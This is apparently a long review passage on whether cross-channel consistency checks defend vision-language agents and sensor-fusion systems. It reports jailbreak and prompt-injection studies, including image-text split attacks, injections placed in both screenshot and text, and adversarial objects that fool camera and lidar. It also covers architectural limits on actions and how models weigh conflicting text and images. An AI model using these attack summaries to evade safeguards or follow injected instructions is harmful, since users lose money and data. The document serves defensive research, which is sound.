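The main tests used LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model from 2023. The table gives average attack success rates on MM-SafetyBench, a collection of harmful requests with images. Each row except the first averages three attacks. The text attacks include long prompts full of fake dialogue, and the image attacks include pictures of written instructions. The combined attacks split the harmful content between the text and the image, for example with a cipher that can only be decoded using colours from the image. Llama Guard 4 is a safety classifier for text and images. When ECSO flags an answer as harmful, it replaces the image with a caption and has the model answer again.

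| Attack | No defense | MirrorCheck | CIDER | Llama Guard 4 | ECSO | FlowGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain harmful request) | 38.2% | 31.9% | 32.6% | 6.2% | 10.4% | 3.2% |
| Text | 54.6% | 48.8% | 49.0% | 6.9% | 52.6% | 11.7% |
| Image | 63.7% | 14.6% | 13.2% | 8.5% | 8.1% | 6.6% |
| Text and image combined | 92.6% | 24.7% | 23.0% | 13.5% | 13.5% | 8.7% |

MirrorCheck and CIDER do little against text attacks, as expected of methods that look for altered images. Llama Guard 4 is better than FlowGuard on text, but FlowGuard's advantage is largest when the harm is spread across text and image. On VLSU, a collection of requests that become harmful only when text and image are combined, 24% of combined attacks got past Llama Guard 4 and 9% got past FlowGuard.

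FlowGuard's overall AUROC was 0.942, and it took about 1.3 seconds per input. It also worked with GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial model from 2025 for which users can see only the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens. Attacks on GPT-4.1-mini succeeded 10.4% of the time on average, compared with about 9% for LLaVA. Yeon and colleagues do not report how often the same attacks succeed on GPT-4.1-mini without FlowGuard, so we can't tell from the 10.4% how much protection FlowGuard added.

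### Why plain agreement is a poor signal

Testing the four features one at a time gave the most important result for consistency checks in general. On VLSU, redundancy had an AUROC of about 0.32. If low agreement counts as suspicious, as FlowGuard's design implies, a random attack looked less suspicious than a random honest input about 68% of the time. An agent that raised an alarm whenever text and image disagreed would have done worse than guessing on these attacks. Synergy alone had an AUROC above 0.88.

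Text and image channels often differ even when there is no attack, because they provide different information. For example, the answer to "What colour is the bus?" is in the photo, not the question. FlowGuard's image-only run also uses a different prompt from the user's, so some disagreement between the two runs is expected. In a split attack, however, the text and image can lead to similar first tokens, and the problem appears only when the model has to answer both at once.

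Reversing the rule, so that high agreement is suspicious, would raise the AUROC on VLSU only to 0.68. It would also miss attacks in which a picture contains a harmful instruction and the text merely tells the model to read it, because agreement is low in those cases. CIDER's attack images, by contrast, matched the text too closely. These attacks share an unusual relation between the channels, so "inconsistency" is a slightly misleading name for the signal. A detector can recognize an unusual relation only if it has learned what the usual one is.

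Synergy may also partly measure a model's uncertainty about whether to comply or refuse, rather than a conflict between channels. This uncertainty affects the first token, and a harmful request can cause it without any manipulation. In fact, FlowGuard's AUROC was highest, at 0.97, for plain harmful requests. FlowGuard does not merely react to sensitive words, since it reduced accuracy by less than three points on harmless questions about sensitive subjects. But all the attacks in these tests tried to obtain a harmful answer. A false button label or an inflated checkout total contains no harmful request, and a model might respond to it with complete confidence. Yeon and colleagues did not test this kind of deception, so their results are much better evidence about jailbreaks than about agents that read false information.

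### Finding the false channel

An alarm does not show which channel an agent should believe, because the gap between two channels is the same whichever one is wrong. Yeon and colleagues describe the same limitation in FlowGuard, writing that synergy "detects instability without identifying the source". FlowGuard's two uniqueness features indicate which channel had more influence on the answer, but greater influence is not a sign that a channel is wrong, since a photo should have the most influence when somebody asks about it.

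Some other methods avoid the problem. MirrorCheck and CIDER assume that any manipulation is in the image. CASCADE discards the image and the caption together, so it never has to choose between them.

A third channel can break a tie between two conflicting channels. Suppose each channel is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others. When two conflict, each is equally likely to be wrong. If a third channel supports "Reservations", either the "Budget Truck" channel is wrong, with a probability of 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.045, or both "Reservations" channels are wrong, with a probability of 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0024. The first is 19 times as likely, so "Reservations" has a 95% probability of being right.

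This calculation fails if the third channel is not independent. The raw HTML and the accessibility tree both derive from the page's code, so a false label in the code can appear in both, and counting them as two votes would favour it. Speech recognisers with different designs are independent in a narrower sense, because they are unlikely to make the same transcription error. However, they all process the same recording and would agree on the words of a faked voice.

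Independent channels also have to agree on most clean inputs. The five-model vote's weak results in the MirrorCheck tests suggest that adding models is not enough. Five models can describe the same clean photo in five different ways, which makes it hard to tell when a difference is a sign of attack.

### What to do after an alarm

The agent can look again by taking a fresh or enlarged screenshot. This can resolve many conflicts that no attacker caused, but it is less useful against an attacker. Xu and colleagues tested a version of CIDER that gave the model the denoised image after an alarm instead of refusing to answer. The model kept nearly all its ability on ordinary tasks, but the defense became much weaker because many denoised images still worked as attacks. A new screenshot can also fail, because the agent needs several more seconds to choose a new action after a cancelled click, and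 a malicious program can change the screen again in that time. A second look is more informative if it uses a channel that the attacker is unlikely to control.

The agent can also ask the user, who knows what they wanted and may recognize the page. For this to help, the agent has to describe the conflict and not just request permission, because a user who sees "Reservations" on the screen cannot tell that the code has a different label and would probably approve the click.

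Stopping is the safest response to a harmful request, and CIDER and FlowGuard do it by default. But if an agent stops partway through a legitimate task, attackers can obstruct the user by making it stop. In Xu's trials without a defense, the agent never clicked a dialog box placed in the middle of the screen, but the box still prevented it from finishing the task.

The best response to an alarm depends on what the agent was about to do. Suppose one alarm in five is a real attack. If the next click would send $500 to the wrong account in a real attack, going ahead has an expected loss of $100, so it is well worth asking the user first. If the click would only open a menu, the agent can reasonably go ahead and check the result.

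## The case against relying on agreement

An agent that stops or looks again when its channels conflict will usually go ahead when they agree. Critics of consistency checks object that agreement is evidence only when the channels can fail separately. A screenshot and an accessibility tree often can't, because the browser builds both from the same page. If a seller writes "Free returns" in the page's code, the words appear on the screen and in the tree. The match shows that the browser is working, but it would occur even if the seller didn't offer free returns.

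### What a second channel adds

In the earlier tie-break between two labels, where each channel was wrong 5% of the time, support from another independent channel was 19 times as likely if a label was right as if it was wrong. Now let c be the chance that a second channel simply repeats the first. The ratio becomes

[c + 0.95(1 − c)] / [c + 0.05(1 − c)]

The ratio is 6.6 when c, the chance of copying, is 10%, which is about two-thirds lower than with no copying. It falls to 1.9 when c is 50% and to 1 when c is 100%, at which point the second channel adds no evidence.

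Numerical estimates behave in a similar way. The rule for combining sight and touch assumed independent errors. Suppose instead that two unbiased estimates each have variance σ² and that their errors have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones. The variance of their average is

(σ² + σ² + 2ρσ²) / 4 = σ²(1 + ρ)/2

With ρ = 0, averaging halves the variance. With ρ = 1, the variance is still σ², so the second estimate gains nothing. The gap between the two estimates has a variance of

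σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

The table gives both results as standard deviations, for two estimates of a button's position that each have a σ of 4 pixels.

| Correlation ρ | σ of the average | σ of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8 pixels | 5.7 pixels |
| 0.5 | 3.5 pixels | 4.0 pixels |
| 0.9 | 3.9 pixels | 1.8 pixels |
| 1 | 4.0 pixels | 0 pixels |

As the correlation ρ between the errors of two estimates rises, the estimates agree more closely and their average becomes less accurate. At ρ = 1 they always agree exactly, including when both are wrong.

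A high correlation does make it easier to detect a change to only one channel, because untampered channels then seldom differ by more than a few pixels. An alarm set at three σ would need a gap of 17 pixels at ρ = 0 but only 5.4 pixels at ρ = 0.9. Comparing the channels does not help against an attacker who writes the source of both.

Adding channels does not solve the problem. For n channels with equal variance σ² and the same correlation ρ between every pair, the variance of the average is σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n, which never falls below ρσ². If ρ is 0.5, the average of a hundred channels has slightly higher variance than the average of two independent ones.

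### Counting copies twice

An agent that overlooks the correlation between channels will be too confident as well as wrong. Suppose a label in the page's code supports "Reservations" with log-odds of +2, or 88%, and the raw HTML, the accessibility tree and the screenshot all repeat it. The correct total is still +2, because the three channels carry the same piece of evidence. An agent that adds them up gets +6, or 99.8%, and so treats a 12% chance of error as about 0.2%.

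Copies can also outweigh an independent source. If the user's booking record contributes −3, the correct sum is −1, which gives the label a 27% chance of being right. Counting the page three times raises the sum to +3 and the chance to 95%.

Trusted multi-view classification, the evidence-counting method described earlier, has the same flaw when its channels are copies. In the earlier example, 8 units of evidence gave "Reservations" a probability of 90%. Combining that channel with an exact copy of itself raises the evidence to 48 units and the probability to 98%, and lowers the uncertainty from 0.2 to 0.04. The formula has no term for how much the channels have in common, so someone has to supply that information separately.

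### The same content in two channels

*MobileInject* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an attacker's content reaches both channels of a phone agent. The study combined nine everyday tasks, such as sending a message or making a calendar entry, with twelve attacker aims, such as exposing private data, and ran the resulting 108 cases on a simulated Android phone. The attacker controlled only content the agent came across while working, such as emails, messages and web pages, and could not change the user's request, the model or the operating system. After every action, a program checked the phone to see whether the user's task or the attacker's aim had been completed.

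The agents received a screenshot and a structured text description of the screen. A message from a stranger normally appears in both, so an attacker can reach both channels without extra access. Testing with the content in only one channel is less realistic.

Nine models ran in each of two agent frameworks, the software that passes observations to a model and carries out its actions. The attacks succeeded in about half of cases in both frameworks, while the agents completed the user's task in only 18% and 11%. In one framework, the attack success rate ranged from 24% for Gemini-3-Flash to 83% for GLM-4.5V. A low rate did not always mean that a model had resisted the attack. In the other framework, GLM-4.6V had a rate of 15%, but it completed none of the users' tasks and adopted the attacker's aim in its written reasoning in 78% of cases.

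Content that appears in both channels appears twice, so the attack might work better simply because of repetition. Wang and colleagues tested this with Gemini-2.5-Flash on four of the nine tasks.

| Where the injected content appeared | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Once, in the text | 68.8% |
| Twice, in the text | 72.9% |
| Twice, in the image | 27.8% |
| Once in each | 85.4% |

Repeating the text added about four points, while putting the second copy in the image instead added more than sixteen. This suggests that a match between channels made the content more persuasive than repetition alone did. The evidence is not conclusive, because if each condition covered twelve aims in four tasks, the difference between 72.9% and 85.4% is six cases out of 48, which could be chance. Wang and colleagues also report exactly 85.4% for a version of the attack with extra persuasive framing, on the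 same model and tasks. If only the two-channel runs in the table had that framing, it would explain some of the difference.

In 30 of the 108 cases, the attack failed with the text alone and with the image alone but succeeded with both. Wang and colleagues explain that the image ties the instruction to what is on the screen, while the text puts it in a form the agent can easily act on. Some reversals would also occur by chance, since agents' behavior varies between runs. The count of 30 would be more informative alongside the number of cases in which one channel succeeded alone but both together failed. However, random variation in the overall success rate seems modest, since three repeats with GLM-4.5V gave rates between 80.6% and 83.3%.

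*MobileInject* measured how agents behaved and did not test a consistency detector. But its two-channel attack by definition places the same instruction in the image and the text, so a check for contradictions between them should find none. Surprisingly, Wang and colleagues still recommend consistency checks between channels as one of three defenses. Their other two suggestions, filtering content by its source and verifying actions against the state of the phone, fit their results better.

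### When an attack makes inputs more consistent

An attack can make image and text match better than unaltered inputs do. In *Hierarchical Attacks for Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied a system in which a master agent and six specialized agents answer questions about photographs. They altered the photograph, the question or both. They then measured consistency as the average cosine similarity between photograph and question, using CLIP, a model that turns images and text into comparable embeddings.

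Consistency was 15.8% for honest inputs, 17.7% when the attacker altered only the photograph, and 20.4% when the attacker altered both. Attacks succeeded 40.7% of the time with the photograph alone and 42.9% with both. A detector that treated low similarity as suspicious would, on average, have scored the attacked inputs as less suspicious than the honest ones. FlowGuard's result for plain agreement was in the same direction.

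Honest inputs had low similarity scores because each question concerned only a small part of its photograph. Zhou and colleagues suggest that scores rose under attack because the altered photographs drew the agents' attention to the same area. But CLIP compares only the inputs, so the agents' attention can't have affected the scores. A simpler explanation is that some attacks added words to the photograph, which made it more like text. The study did not test similarity as a detector, and averages do not show how much the scores of honest and attacked inputs overlap. It is therefore unclear how well a detector that flagged unusually high similarity would work.

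When attacks on the inputs caused a failure in the study, several agents gave the same or compatible wrong answers in 58.8% of cases, while the error stayed within one agent in 40.9%. A second agent is therefore a weak safeguard if it looks at the same altered photograph.

### One object that misleads two sensors

Physical sensors seem more likely to be independent. A camera records light, while lidar, the laser scanner on many self-driving cars, measures distance by timing its own pulses. A sticker can change how an object looks without changing its shape, so it may cause the camera system to misidentify the object without affecting the lidar. Many designers of self-driving cars have therefore assumed that at least one sensor will remain correct during an attack.

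Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, challenged this assumption with objects whose shape misled both sensors. They had full knowledge of the detection software, which came from the open-source driving systems Baidu Apollo and Autoware. In simulated tests based on recorded traffic scenes, the software failed to detect the objects more than 91% of the time. A lidar on a real vehicle missed a 3D-printed version in 107 of 108 frames. In a miniature scene with real devices, camera and lidar both missed the object at 85% to 90% of positions.

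In a driving simulator, an Apollo car approaching at 30 km/h hit an altered traffic cone in all 100 runs but stopped for an ordinary cone every time. Neither the camera software nor the lidar software detected the altered cone in any frame, so both had missed it before Apollo combined their results. Because both sensors' results agreed that the road was clear, a consistency check would have found no conflict.

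The experiment did not test the complete system on a real moving car. Apollo and Autoware also combined sensors through fixed rules, whereas many newer detectors merge the data inside one neural network. *AdvMTO* (Cui, Tan and colleagues, 2026) adapted the 2021 method to two of these newer detectors. It succeeded 72.5% of the time against DeepInteraction but only 3.0% against BEVFusion. The paper's own method, which changed a cone's colours and shape, raised these rates to 100% and 80.7%. Cui and colleagues knew the detectors' internal workings and inserted the cones digitally into recorded data, so the results do not show that a manufactured cone would work on the road.

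They also measured what happened when only one sensor received the altered data. The table gives each detector's average confidence that a cone was present. An attack counted as successful if confidence fell below 0.3.

| Altered data | BEVFusion | DeepInteraction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Camera only | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Lidar only | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Both | 0.18 | 0.02 |

DeepInteraction almost completely failed to detect the cone when the attack changed only the camera data, although the lidar data still showed an ordinary cone. BEVFusion was more sensitive to the lidar. An unaffected second sensor is therefore not enough if the system gives it too little influence. Comparing separate camera and lidar detectors might have exposed this attack, because the two sensors' data conflicted.

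Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-OBJ*, inserted digital figures of pedestrians into recordings of ten traffic scenes. They tested two detectors, one using only a camera and one combining camera and lidar, and had access only to the detectors' final outputs. The camera detector missed ordinary figures 5% of the time and the combined detector 20% of the time. Both missed them 1% of the time, the rate expected if their failures were independent (0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01). When the figures were designed to fool both detectors, both missed them 64% of the time.

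An engineer who tested only ordinary pedestrians could have concluded from the 1% that both detectors would rarely fail together on the road. That conclusion holds only while nobody is trying to make them fail. The correlation that matters for security includes cases in which one person interferes with both detectors, and the engineer can't measure it by testing scenes without an attacker, however many there are.

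Attackers can also make two sensors agree on something that does not exist. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) describes a test in which the researchers added a false car or pedestrian at matching positions in the camera and lidar data of 400 scenes. The detection software reported the false object in 342 scenes, or 85.5%. Khan and Hasan simulated the altered sensor outputs and did not build equipment to produce them. The test also does not show how much the agreement between sensors mattered, because convincing lidar data alone may have produced some of the false detections.

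Adding a third sensor makes an attack harder but doesn't guarantee that at least one sensor will be unaffected. Cao and colleagues thought radar might make their attack harder but could not fundamentally prevent it, because an object's shape affects radar too. In *SoK*, a review of 48 studies, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) describe later work by Zhu and others in which objects interfered with camera, lidar and radar together. The review found few studies of attacks on combined sensors and a lack of defenses based on consistency between sensors. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) covers attacks on the camera or the radar but excludes the hardest case, attacks on both at once.

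### Judging information by its source

If agreement between channels is unreliable, an agent can instead track who could have written each piece of information. The user's request has authority. A web page, an email or a photograph may contain useful facts, but any instructions in it have no authority, however many channels repeat them. A screenshot and a tree of the same page would both carry a label such as "written by the website", and combining them would not give the page's content more authority.

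Asking a model to respect this distinction does not work reliably. In *MobileInject*, one defense used markers to separate observed content from the user's instructions. Against GLM-4.5V, the most vulnerable model, the attack success rate was 83.3% without the markers and 84.3% with them. The most effective prompt, which told the model to reason about safety in a structured way, lowered the rate to 70.4%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

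Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, argue that training cannot fully solve the problem either. The markers that separate the user's request from observed content are tokens like any others, so an attacker can imitate them. A model may learn to tell the difference in most cases, but it cannot verify where a passage came from. They conclude that software outside the model has to record the source and enforce the limits, and they propose three mechanisms for this.

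1. **A fixed list of actions.** The model can only propose actions from the list, such as sending an email to a named address. An ordinary program with fixed rules then allows or refuses each proposal, and only approved actions run.
2. **Labels on information.** Each document, message or result carries a label such as "untrusted", "internal" or "confidential". The software blocks any transfer that would send confidential information to a less trusted destination, unless somebody explicitly approves its release.
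3. **Separate components.** One component reads untrusted content and proposes actions but can't carry them out. Another carries out approved actions and receives only labelled summaries or extracted details, never the raw content.

Suppose a document contains hidden text that causes the model to try to email the user's private key to a stranger. The model may propose the email, but the rules block it because the key is confidential and the recipient is not authorized to receive it. This defense works without recognizing the attack, whether the instruction was in an image, in text or in both.

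Limits on actions can also contain some deceptions that are consistent across every channel. An inflated checkout total, as in the earlier shopping test, looks the same in the screenshot and the tree. If a shop raised a total from $90 to $108, a $100 spending limit enforced outside the model would stop the payment, whether or not the agent detected the increase.

### What fixed limits cost

The same limit would not stop a false total of $99. Bhattarai and Vu promise only that the agent cannot take forbidden actions. It can still do harm through permitted ones, such as sending a misleading email or buying the wrong product from an approved shop. An agent also has to believe some of what it reads. The price of a hotel room usually comes from the hotel's own website, and labelling the price "untrusted" does not show whether it is right.

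The rules are difficult to write, as Bhattarai and Vu acknowledge, because strict rules block legitimate work and loose ones permit harmful actions. Labels can also spread too far. If every summary inherits the label of its least trusted source, an agent that reads the web will soon have little information it can use freely. A person can fix this by releasing particular items, but that takes time. One of Bhattarai and Vu's example rules requires the user to confirm before an agent opens confidential material straight after reading something untrusted. A web agent reads untrusted content at almost every step, so it could need confirmation very often.

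Limits on an agent's actions are harder to enforce when it works through a screen. "Send an email to this address" has a clear meaning, but "click at this position" can open a menu or transfer money. To tell which, the program that enforces the rules would need to know what the button does, and that description comes from the website. A limit on clicks would therefore depend on the same page that the agent is trying not to trust. Limits are more dependable where the consequences are explicit, such as at the bank that makes the payment or in the software that sends a file. Limits there protect the most serious actions but leave many smaller ones uncovered.

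In a position paper, Bhattarai and Vu set targets for a working system. It should wrongly block fewer than 5% of actions on ordinary tasks, reduce task success by less than 10% and usually take under 50 milliseconds to approve an action. The paper reports no experiment showing that a system can meet these targets. The guarantee also depends on the enforcing program having no errors and on every important action passing through it.

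### When checks between channels still help

Defenders of consistency checks can accept most of this and reply that agents should compare better channels. Two channels are usefully separate if their ordinary errors have different causes and no likely attacker can alter both. *Agent-OBJ* offers some support for this. Its two detectors shared a camera, but they did not usually fail together unless Li and colleagues targeted both. Figures designed to fool only the camera detector fooled it 78% of the time, but both detectors missed them in only 20% of trials. Figures designed to fool only the combined detector fooled it 87% of the time, and both missed them in 14% of trials.

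Whether two sources are separate depends on the attacker as well as the equipment. A robot's joint sensors are a useful check on its camera if the attacker can only place objects in view, but not if the attacker has taken over the robot's software. A screenshot and a tree are separate enough to expose a malicious program that draws a false window over the browser, because the program changes the screen but not the page's code, but they are not separate if the website itself is deceptive.

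An agent can therefore use information about sources to decide which comparisons are worth making. If it doubts a checkout total, it learns less from reading the total again in the tree than from checking the payment request that the bank displays, because the shop cannot choose how the bank reports the amount. If the page shows $90 and the bank's request is for $108, the agent has good reason to stop. A match at $90 is also informative, since the shop could not have produced it just by changing its own page.

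## Do current models weight text and images by reliability?

If an agent's designers add no weighting rule or consistency check, the agent settles conflicts between text and images in whatever way its vision-language model learned in training. Published tests seem to contradict each other on this, with models following almost any text in some tests and keeping to the image in others.

The phrase "blind faith in text" comes from Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*. They gave ten VLMs a picture, a question about it and a passage that supported a wrong answer, along with a warning that the text might contain errors. For cases where a model's answer with only the picture differed from its answer with only the text, they counted how often its answer with both matched the text-only answer. The table gives this share for six of the models, leaving out answers that matched neither.

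| Model | Everyday photos | Scanned documents | Maths with figures | Website brands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 10% | 3% | 29% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 18% | 49% | 1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 52% | 52% | 80% | 7% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 29% | 37% | 70% | 3% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 59% | 57% | 61% | 60% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 86% | 88% | 84% | 59% |

The last column is closest to a web agent's situation. The models were given a screenshot of a website and its HTML, with a false brand name inserted in the HTML as a phishing site might do. Molmo's accuracy at naming the brand fell from 87% to 41%, while Claude Sonnet's and GPT-4o's did not fall. "Blind faith" is therefore a good description of some small open models, but not of the two strongest commercial models in the test.

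Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, also found the opposite fault, in which models favour the image over the text. They paired photos with false captions and asked four models of about 7 billion parameters to report either what was in the photo or what the caption said. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision made far more errors when asked for the caption than for the photo, because they often named the object in the photo instead. Qwen2.5-VL was fairly balanced on most datasets but favoured the caption on two datasets of low-resolution images.

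In *Grounding on Request* (2026), all three models tested favoured the text on one benchmark, but the two Qwen models favoured the image on two others. So whether a model appears to favour text or images can depend on the benchmark.

Models favor text more clearly when the text and image carry instructions rather than facts. *Render Before Reading* (2026) gave six models two conflicting instructions, such as to reply "HELLO" and to reply "GOODBYE", one as text and the other inside an image. All six almost always followed either instruction when it was given alone. When given both, the models followed the text more often, by a factor of 2 (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 300 (Kimi-K2.6).

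### How certainty changes the choice

The results are mixed partly because the tests differ in how easy each channel is to read. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied this deliberately in *When Modalities Conflict*, where they asked six LLaVA and Qwen-VL models for the colour of a shape. They made the image harder by shrinking the shape, covering part of it or adding other shapes, and made the text harder by replacing "The square is blue" with a hint about the wings of a morpho butterfly.

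For each example they measured the entropy, or uncertainty, of the model's answer with the text alone, Hₜ, and with the image alone, Hᵥ. They then calculated

relative uncertainty = 2(Hₜ − Hᵥ) / (Hₜ + Hᵥ)

The value is negative when the model is more certain about the text. In all six models, the chance of following the text fell steadily as the value rose. The models differed in their *balance point*, the value at which they followed text and image equally often. An unbiased model would have a balance point of 0. A model with a balance point of −1 would follow the two equally often only when the text's entropy was a third of the image's, so it would strongly prefer images. The Qwen models had negative balance points, and the LLaVA models had balance points near or above zero.

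Counting how often a model follows the text or the image can give the wrong idea of which it prefers. Qwen2-VL followed the image more often than Qwen2.5-VL did, but mainly because it found more of these images easy. When certainty was equal, Qwen2.5-VL preferred images more strongly.

### A rule that predicts the choice

Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, expressed this pattern as an equation and tested it against alternatives. They assembled 2,765 questions, each with an image that supported one answer and a passage that supported another. For example, a photo showed a green traffic light and the passage said all the lights were red. The images were scanned documents, everyday photos and street-level scenes.

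They blurred each image to six levels and, separately, replaced between 0% and 100% of the words in each passage with random ones, again in six steps. Every question therefore appeared in 36 versions. The four models were Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen3.5-4B, Gemma3-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash, all small and open. The rule is

s = β_T·e_T + β_V·e_V + π₀

- **s** is the log-odds of the text's answer against the image's answer when the model has both channels. A positive value favours the text.
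- **π₀** is the same log-odds when the model has only the question. It captures any preference between "red" and "green" before the model has any evidence.
- **e_T** is the change in log-odds when the model gets the passage alone, and **e_V** is the change when it gets the image alone. The image supports the other answer, so e_V is usually negative.
- **β_T** and **β_V** are weights, fitted once for each model and type of image. A weight of 1 means that a channel moves the answer as much in company as it does alone.

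e_T and e_V reflect reliability, because blurring an image or scrambling a passage moves its evidence towards zero. The two β weights don't change with blur, so they measure a fixed bias towards one channel.

On the street scenes with clean inputs, Qwen3.5-4B had an average e_T of 4.77, an average e_V of −1.65 and a π₀ of −0.10. Its weights were 0.48 for text and 0.71 for images. The rule gives 0.48 × 4.77 − 0.71 × 1.65 − 0.10, or about 1.0, which corresponds to a 73% chance that the model gives the text's answer. The model usually follows the text, even though it weights images about one and a half times as heavily, because the text supplies nearly three times as much evidence.

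### How well the rule works

Barua and colleagues fitted the weights using only versions in which at most one channel was degraded. They then predicted s for new questions in which both channels were degraded. The table gives R², the share of the variation in s that each rule predicted, averaged over the three types of image.

| Model | Follow the more confident channel | Add both with weights of 1 | Add both with fitted weights | Fitted weights plus interaction |
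|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

A model that deferred to its more confident channel would also have shifted from image to text as the image blurred. But that rule predicted much less of the variation, which is good evidence that the less confident channel still influences the output.

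The weights also generalized to kinds of damage that weren't used to fit them. Barua and colleagues blacked out pixels instead of blurring the images, and had a language model rewrite the passages so that they stayed fluent but supported the answer less and less. The original weights predicted the new choices almost as well as newly fitted weights did, with R² at most about 0.02 lower.

The results largely explain why some models follow text and others follow images. With clean inputs, the text supplied 1.4 to 3.8 times as much evidence as the image, probably because a passage states the answer while an image has to be interpreted. Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.6V gave images more weight on all three types, with text weights 0.56 to 0.68 times as large as their image weights. Gemma3 weighted the two channels nearly equally, or text slightly more, and followed the text more often. Larger versions of Qwen2.5-VL,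 Qwen3.5 and Gemma3, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, fitted the rule about as well as the smaller ones, and only Qwen3.5 clearly favoured images at both sizes.

All the fitted weights in the four main models were below 1, so each channel moved the answer less when the other was present. Measurement noise probably explains some of this reduction, since several weights rose to about 1 when Barua and colleagues fitted averages instead of single examples. The method also scores only two candidate answers, neither of which is that the channels disagree. When the models could reason before choosing between the same two answers, their choice matched the sign of s in 75% to 82% of the cases where they chose consistently.

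Additive evidence also explains a result from Pan and colleagues. As they blurred an image, Qwen3's accuracy from the image alone declined gradually, but when a conflicting text was present, its answers switched abruptly from the image to the text. Suppose the text always contributes 4 in log-odds, the model weights both sources equally, and blur reduces the image's evidence from 5 to 3. Accuracy from the image alone falls only from 99% to 95%, but the chance that the model sides with the image over the text drops from 73% to 27%. An agent's choice can therefore flip at a level of blur that seems harmless when its designers test images alone.

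### Forced fusion or causal inference?

The fitted rule resembles forced fusion more than the causal inference found in people, though this is an interpretation that Barua and colleagues did not test. Under causal inference, the model should combine the two channels less when they conflict strongly, so the influence of the text would depend on what the image supports. Barua and colleagues added the term β_I·e_T·e_V to allow for this dependence, and it raised R² by at most 0.001. A random forest, which can fit far more complicated relations between the same measurements, gained at most 0.015.

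But their data could have hidden causal inference. Every example contained a conflict, and every passage was about the thing in the picture, so a model that could judge whether the passage and picture belonged together might have reached the same judgement each time. "Red" and "green" also have no measurable gap between them, unlike a flash and a sound 20 degrees apart.

*Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested three models of about 7 billion parameters with prompts that misstated the number of objects in a picture, such as a request to describe the four waterlilies in a picture of three. With two to four objects, the models mostly gave the true number, and followed the prompt mainly when it was wrong by only one. With more than four objects, they repeated the prompt's number up to 80% to 90% of the time, however wrong it was. For example, one model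 described fifty-nine cats, as prompted, in a picture of nine.

Causal inference and simply adding the evidence from the prompt and the image both predict the return to the image at larger gaps. A clear picture of three flowers is slight evidence against four and overwhelming evidence against eight, so a model that only added evidence would follow the image at eight without judging whether the prompt and the picture belong together. The fifty-nine cats are hard to reconcile with human-like causal inference, which should have almost eliminated the prompt's influence at a gap that large.

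A better experiment would keep the noise in both channels constant and vary only the gap between the values they give. For example, the image could show a marker at 0.40 on a ruler while a sentence places it anywhere between 0.40 and 0.95. As with the flash and the sound, a shift that remains a fixed fraction of the gap would suggest forced fusion, while a shift that fades at large gaps would suggest causal inference. The experimenters could also vary how often the sentence and the image had agreed on earlier trials, which should change how strongly a causal-inference model combines them.

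### Estimating lengths and positions

Two studies have already used the ruler and similar tasks from research on human perception, though not to answer that question. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (Ma, Wang and Fountas, 2025) introduced BayesBench, in which models estimate the position of a marker, the ratio of two lines and the straight-line distance between the ends of a winding path. The models get each problem as text, as an image or as both. Ma and colleagues compared each model's error when given both with the error of a reliability-weighted average of its text-only and image-only answers.

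The nine models tested included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, GPT-5 Mini and Llama-4 Maverick. On the line task, many gave the image less weight when it was blurred. But accurate models did not always weight the inputs well. GPT-5 Mini was almost perfect on the path task from text alone, so it should have nearly ignored the much less precise image. Instead, it gave the image too much weight and did worse than the reliability-weighted average would have.

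A weighting mistake like this does little harm when two channels are equally reliable, as with people who trust sight slightly too much, but far more when they are unequal. Suppose the text has a σ of 0.01 and the image a σ of 0.10. The image should get a weight of 0.01. If it gets 0.2 instead, the combined σ is about 0.022, more than twice the σ from using the text alone.

By contrast, Llama-4 Maverick beat the reliability-weighted average. Ma and colleagues suggest that it combined text and images non-linearly, because a random forest predicted its combined answers better than any weighted average did.

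Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, made both the image and the text noisy. Six VLMs estimated where a marker lay on a ruled line. The image showed the marker as a blob, at six levels of blur and speckle, and a sentence gave its position as an interval, at six widths. On some trials, the positions given by the image and the sentence differed by 0.05 or 0.10 of the line's length. Xie and Alanwar measured each model's errors when it had only the image or only the sentence, then calculated how much weight an ideal observer with those errors would give the image.

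All six models gave the image more weight when the ideal observer did, but the increase was too small. The slope, or the rise in a model's weight per unit rise in the ideal weight, was 0.82 for Qwen3-VL-32B, 0.69 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 0.43 for Qwen3-VL-8B, 0.35 for InternVL3.5-8B, 0.25 for Idefics3-8B and 0.11 for Phi-4-multimodal. These slopes are for an ideal observer that treats all positions in an interval as equally likely. If it assumes a bell-shaped spread instead, they range from 0.23 to 0.99.

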